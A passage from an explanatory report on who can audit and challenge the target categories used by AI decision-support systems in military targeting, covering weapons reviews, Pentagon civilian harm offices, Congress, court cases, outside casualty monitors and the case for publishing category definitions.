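After all seven steps, the auditors still cannot say whether soldiers may attack the 25 drivers and occasional fighters. They know what these people did, how each definition treats them, and who adopted the definition that the army uses. With a larger sample, the auditors could estimate more precisely how many such people there are, but this would not help them answer the question.

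A vote among the experts would not help much. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how people apply the rule of proportionality, which limits the civilian deaths that an attack on a military target may cause. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, those surveyed included 289 academic experts from 11 countries and 234 military officers. The experts and officers did not converge on how many deaths were acceptable. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because, unlike laypeople, they responded well to the factors that should matter. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article on the experiment, argues that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all. That may be too pessimistic about questions of membership, where both sides at least have written tests, but a panel's majority would still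 show only which view was more popular among the people the auditors invited.

Auditors can still reject some definitions. Neither the ICRC's guidance nor the American approach allows attacks on civil defence workers who only rescue people, so the army has no serious alternative reading of the law to justify listing them. It also cannot defend its 68% as the share of lawful targets. For the drivers, it would have to choose a reading of the law, name the official who chose it, and explain why ten points of extra risk to one group were worth taking.

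## Who can challenge a category, and with what access

The auditors in the invented territory could trace the wider label to one data scientist because the army gave them everything they asked for. No army is known to have done this for a real targeting system. In practice, people with more access to a system are usually less free to discuss what they find.

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel | What it has achieved |
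|---|---|---|---|
| Military lawyers who review weapons | Classified files, if someone sends the system for review | Changes to a system, where commanders must follow their advice | Mostly unknown, because few states publish reviews |
| Pentagon civilian harm offices | Strike records and allegations of harm | Nothing directly; they advise | Policies that survive, with far fewer resources |
| Congress | Classified briefings | Documents and testimony, by subpoena; new laws | Official admissions about past strikes; draft rules for targeting software |
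| Courts | What the parties submit, minus state secrets | Binding orders | Standards of evidence in Israel; no ruling on the merits in the main US case |
| Outside monitors | Witnesses, local media, leaks | Nothing | Counts of the dead that governments have had to answer |

### Lawyers inside the military

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use. The reviewers are normally government lawyers with security clearances, so they could ask what "operative" means before anyone acts on the label. But states do not have to publish their reviews under the article, and neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

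Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers decision support systems. A program that ranks names injures nobody by itself, so a state can argue that it is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare. Others can argue that a system supplying many of the names on a target list is part of how the army fights, and therefore part of its method of warfare. The second reading is more sensible, because otherwise an army could escape review by keeping the software that chooses targets separate from the missile.

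Timing is also a problem because a lawyer reviews a system when the army adopts it. In the invented territory, a lawyer who approved the model in January would have approved a search for fighters. After the label changed in March, the program had the same name and screen, but it was being used to find different people. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews calls for a new review when a modification changes what a weapon does. But people may not recognize new labels as such a modification, because adding rows to a training set looks like routine data work.

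SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, August 2025) gives reviewers a legal reason to examine labels and proxies. The study draws on five interviews and a Stockholm workshop where 15 experts from governments, industry, universities, civil society and the ICRC discussed hypothetical cases. In one case, a drone held its fire when it detected a person with arms raised above the head. Several participants objected that people surrender differently in different cultures.

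The study's main argument concerns the duty of precaution, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. SIPRI reads this duty as covering planning, and arguably the earlier choice of training data and proxies. For example, an army might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of a fighter in a region where migrant workers commonly use them. A challenger would not have to prove that the army meant to harm civilians, since negligently failing to take reasonable steps may be enough for a violation. In a post on the ICRC's blog, Bruun and Bo conclude that addressing bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice.

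The law on target profiles is unsettled. The study reports that some experts think overly general profiles are hard to reconcile with the principle of distinction, while others think the law gives armies broad discretion to design them. On the study's account, that discretion ends when a criterion is unreasonable and produces foreseeable, systematic errors. This standard would help anyone contesting a category, because an audit can show that errors were foreseeable much more easily than it can show intent.

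The study also defines bias as something unintended. That definition covers the prepaid phones, but not an army that deliberately labels policemen as operatives. A reviewer who has only a checklist for bias could miss such a label.

SIPRI recommends that states train or hire people who can recognise bias when buying AI, set out what they think the law requires of them, and use the risk of bias to decide what limits military AI needs. Publishing a legal position matters most here, because others can then hold the state to it. Recognising bias in a system depends on access to its training data. Some officials told the researchers that they would never buy a system without seeing that data, but it is unclear how many governments take that view, and private companies train many of the models that military systems are built on.

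### The Pentagon's civilian harm offices

Since 2021, the Pentagon has developed policies and staff to help commanders prevent, investigate and learn from civilian deaths. The staff would be well placed to challenge a bad category because they see the results of strikes across different units. But they advise commanders and cannot overrule them.

Their resources have shrunk drastically since early 2025, although the policies formally remain in force, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The administration also wanted to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine. An unnamed defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that it could not do so unless Congress changed the law requiring the centre to exist. A legal mandate can evidently keep an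 office open without giving it enough staff to check many strikes.

The public also gets less information than it used to. US Africa Command has acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia in 2026, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*. Without those figures, outsiders cannot see how the command classifies the dead.

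### What Congress can find out

Congressional committees can subpoena documents, question officials under oath and refuse funding. In theory, these powers make Congress the strongest outside check on an American targeting category. But a subpoena usually needs the support of the majority party, which may not want to embarrass a president from its own party.

The boat strikes test these powers because the government has withheld both the legal opinion and the list of groups from the public. Even after a classified briefing, Representative Sara Jacobs was unclear about what counted as a "connection". A member who gets an answer in a classified briefing is not allowed to repeat it to constituents or to an outside lawyer who could judge whether it makes sense.

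Just Security's *U.S. Boat Strike Campaign* lists questions for lawmakers to ask officials with direct knowledge of the attacks. In *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, wants Congress to find out whether Pentagon leaders followed their own procedures for identifying targets. Following the procedures would not be enough, because if the rule accepts any "connection", an officer can apply it faithfully to a fisherman.

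The problem predates the boat strikes. In 2022, Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told a Senate committee that the executive branch had kept expanding the categories of people it could kill on the president's say-so.

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members, held a hearing in Washington that dealt with AI in targeting. Witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and nobody from the Pentagon.

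The commission could have done little about an absent official. Its founding resolution, the *Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission Establishment Resolution* (Congressional Record, 2008), gives it no authority to act on legislation and does not mention subpoenas. The hearing could put criticism on record, but it could not make anyone produce a definition. The Armed Services Committees would have to ask for one. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

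Congress may have more effect by changing the rules. The House version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons, to software for planning and "target development". Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said this would be a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's article *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The revised policy would have to cover auditability and traceability, which an auditor needs to reconstruct who changed a label. The Senate version would require an incident repository and reviews of AI used in targeting, including an updated legal review.

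Neither version was law in mid-October 2026. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its bill by then, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate version. The two chambers normally negotiate a joint text before a final vote in December or January.

These provisions would be better at catching malfunctions than at catching bad definitions. Just Security points out that most of the proposals behind the Senate text focus on technical failures, and that none systematically requires assessing how a particular AI system will affect civilians. A model that flags policemen because someone labelled them as operatives has not malfunctioned, so nobody would have a reason to enter it in the repository.

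One of those proposals, by Senator Elissa Slotkin, would allow exceptions to a ban on certain autonomous weapons if the system made no more errors than a trained operator. This test has the same weakness, because if the operator and the machine use the same definition, comparing them shows which applies it more consistently but doesn't reveal whether the definition is bad. The Senate bill left this exception out.

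### What courts have demanded

Israel's Supreme Court has gone further than most courts in reviewing who may be killed. In 2002 the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel and a Palestinian human rights group challenged the government's policy of targeted killings. The government argued that judges should not decide the matter. In December 2006 the court ruled that it could review the policy, and that such killings were neither always lawful nor always unlawful.

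The judgment, written by Aharon Barak, set conditions for attacking a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities. The army needs strong and convincing information about that person, and it bears a heavy burden of proof. It must arrest the person instead if that is feasible, and expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate. After the attack, an independent body must thoroughly investigate the circumstances and whether the army identified the right person.

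The court also decided some of what counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. It held that people take a direct part if they drive ammunition to the place where fighters will use it, plan an attack or send others to carry one out, but not if they sell fighters food or medicine, give them money or spread their propaganda. The judges did this without seeing a target list, which suggests that courts can rule on a definition even when they cannot inspect the intelligence.

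Enforcing the conditions is harder, because an inquiry that reports years after an attack cannot correct a model that produces new names every day. In July 2002 the Israeli air force dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in Gaza City, killing Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, and at least 13 civilians. The government set up a commission on the attack in 2008, and it reported in 2011, almost nine years after the bombing. It found that the harm to civilians had been disproportionate but unintended, and that nobody should be prosecuted.

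A change of legal category may also weaken the judgment. The court treated the militants as civilians who had lost their protection, and set conditions for attacking such civilians. The Israeli military now says it may also target members of organised armed groups on the basis of their membership. It can argue that the court's conditions do not apply to them, although the requirement of solid evidence about the individual would make just as much sense for deciding who is a member.

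American courts have not gone that far. In March 2017 two journalists sued the US government, alleging that it had put them on a list of people to kill. One was Ahmad Zaidan, whom SKYNET had scored highly. The other was Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American who reported from rebel-held Syria and said he had narrowly survived five airstrikes in 2016.

In June 2018 Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claims. She found that the leaked slide showed officials suspected him of terrorism, but did not plausibly show that they meant to kill him. She let Kareem's case continue, partly because an American citizen has a constitutional right to due process. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would endanger national security if revealed, and in September 2019 she dismissed his case too. In January 2021 an appeals court ordered dismissal on a different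 ground. It found that so many forces were fighting in Syria that Kareem's account did not plausibly show the United States had been aiming at him.

No judge decided whether either man was on such a list or whether the evidence justified putting him there. To get into court, each had to show that the government had classified him as a target, but the government held the proof. Zaidan had more evidence than almost anyone else could expect to have, because someone had leaked a slide with his name on it.

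Courts have been more willing to order the release of legal reasoning than of evidence about individuals. In 2014 an appeals court in New York ordered the government to publish much of the Justice Department memorandum on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, after lawsuits by the New York Times and the ACLU. Officials had defended the killing so openly that they could no longer claim the legal argument was secret. The ruling might help people who want the legal opinion on the boat strikes, since officials have defended those in public too.

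### The civilian contrast

Dutch judges treated secrecy very differently in a welfare case. System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined government records on matters such as tax, benefits and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid detection. Civil society groups sued. Dutch law lets organisations bring cases in the public interest, so nobody had to prove that SyRI had flagged them.

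On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the system was not transparent enough for anyone to check whether the intrusion was justified. The government did not appeal. Secrecy, which stopped Kareem's challenge, was a large part of the reason the government lost in The Hague.

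Under Article 86 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, people can demand an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including many used in welfare and policing, significantly affects them. The explanation must clearly set out the system's part in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on how a system is used, so a program that is exempt when an army uses it to rank suspects could fall under the Act if a welfare office used it.

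This right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for these high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. It is therefore too early to judge how well explanations work. Even a good explanation may not cover how the category was defined. An applicant who is told "The system gave you a high score because you have changed address four times" learns which proxy counted against him, but not who decided what "investigation-worthy" means.

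A right to an explanation would also be hard to transfer to targeting, because an army cannot tell a suspected commander in advance why it plans to attack him. It could give its reasons afterwards to his family, or to an independent body of the kind the Israeli court required.

### What outside monitors can establish

Airwars and similar groups have no right to see the military's evidence, so they compare local news, social media posts and witness accounts with what armies announce. In February 2020, Airwars estimated that American strikes had killed between 71 and 139 civilians in Somalia since 2007, while Africa Command acknowledged two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Two months later, the command began publishing quarterly reports on allegations of civilian deaths.

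Monitors have the most effect when someone with legal power uses their work. In August 2026, in a report that Congress requires it to produce, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians. Airwars had already documented the campaign strike by strike, as it describes in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), so there was a public record to compare with the official one.

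Investigating the software is harder. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars published with The Intercept that November, examines Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The study compares the two years before its arrival with the two years after, using figures summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

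| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The per-strike figures are calculated from the first two rows. Most of the increase in deaths came from more frequent strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the added strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain, because it compares about 9 strikes with a little over 30, and chance alone could produce a rise of that size.

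The study finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. It also cannot show that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi does not claim it did. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the near-certainty standard there. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on contractors. The increase in bombing had begun by then. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, an archived report from January 2018, records at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's number.

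Whether Maven helped with a given strike remains classified in nearly every case. If researchers knew this for each of the 153 strikes, they could compare attacks made with and without the software under the same rules of engagement. The comparison would be imperfect, since commanders might have used Maven for harder targets, but it would be far better than comparing two periods in which almost everything changed.

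The exception is a 2019 attack in Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm, and two of his friends died. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. If his account is right, the software made no error in detecting a vehicle. People decided that those inside it were hostile. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so nobody outside the military knows why they were judged hostile.

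### How much an enemy could learn

Armies have good reason to keep proxies secret, since militants who learned that changing SIM cards raised their scores would stop doing it. Some numbers are equally sensitive. An armed group that knew how many civilian deaths a commander would accept to kill a junior fighter could keep enough civilians nearby to deter a strike.

This argument is strongest for the weakest proxies, because the closer a criterion is to the conduct that makes someone a lawful target, the less an enemy gains from reading it. For example, a fighter can evade a rule about SIM cards by sending notes by hand, but to evade a rule about firing mortars he has to stop firing them.

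The argument for secrecy is also much weaker for definitions than for proxies. An army can say that "operative" excludes civil defence workers without revealing which phone records its model uses. A fighter might respond by putting on a rescuer's vest, but the law already protects rescuers, so the army's statement gives him little new information. The Pentagon publishes its test for membership of an armed group in a manual, with examples of the evidence it accepts. An army that publishes this much can hardly claim that it would help the enemy to say whether its software follows the same test.

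Security-cleared reviewers could examine what has to stay secret, including proxies, cut-offs and training labels. They need the right to choose which files they see, since an army that picks the sample influences the result. The public cannot check their findings, though, and the reviewers may come to depend on the goodwill of the people they inspect. Publishing the category's definition and the default rule for people whose status is unknown would reduce both problems, because outsiders would know what question the reviewers had to answer.

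Reviewers do not always need to hold the data. An army could run their tests itself and report the results, as Amsterdam did for the journalists. A test could be as simple as counting how many people on the army's list work for the police or civil defence. The army would have to report only two numbers, and a cleared inspector could confirm that it had counted honestly.
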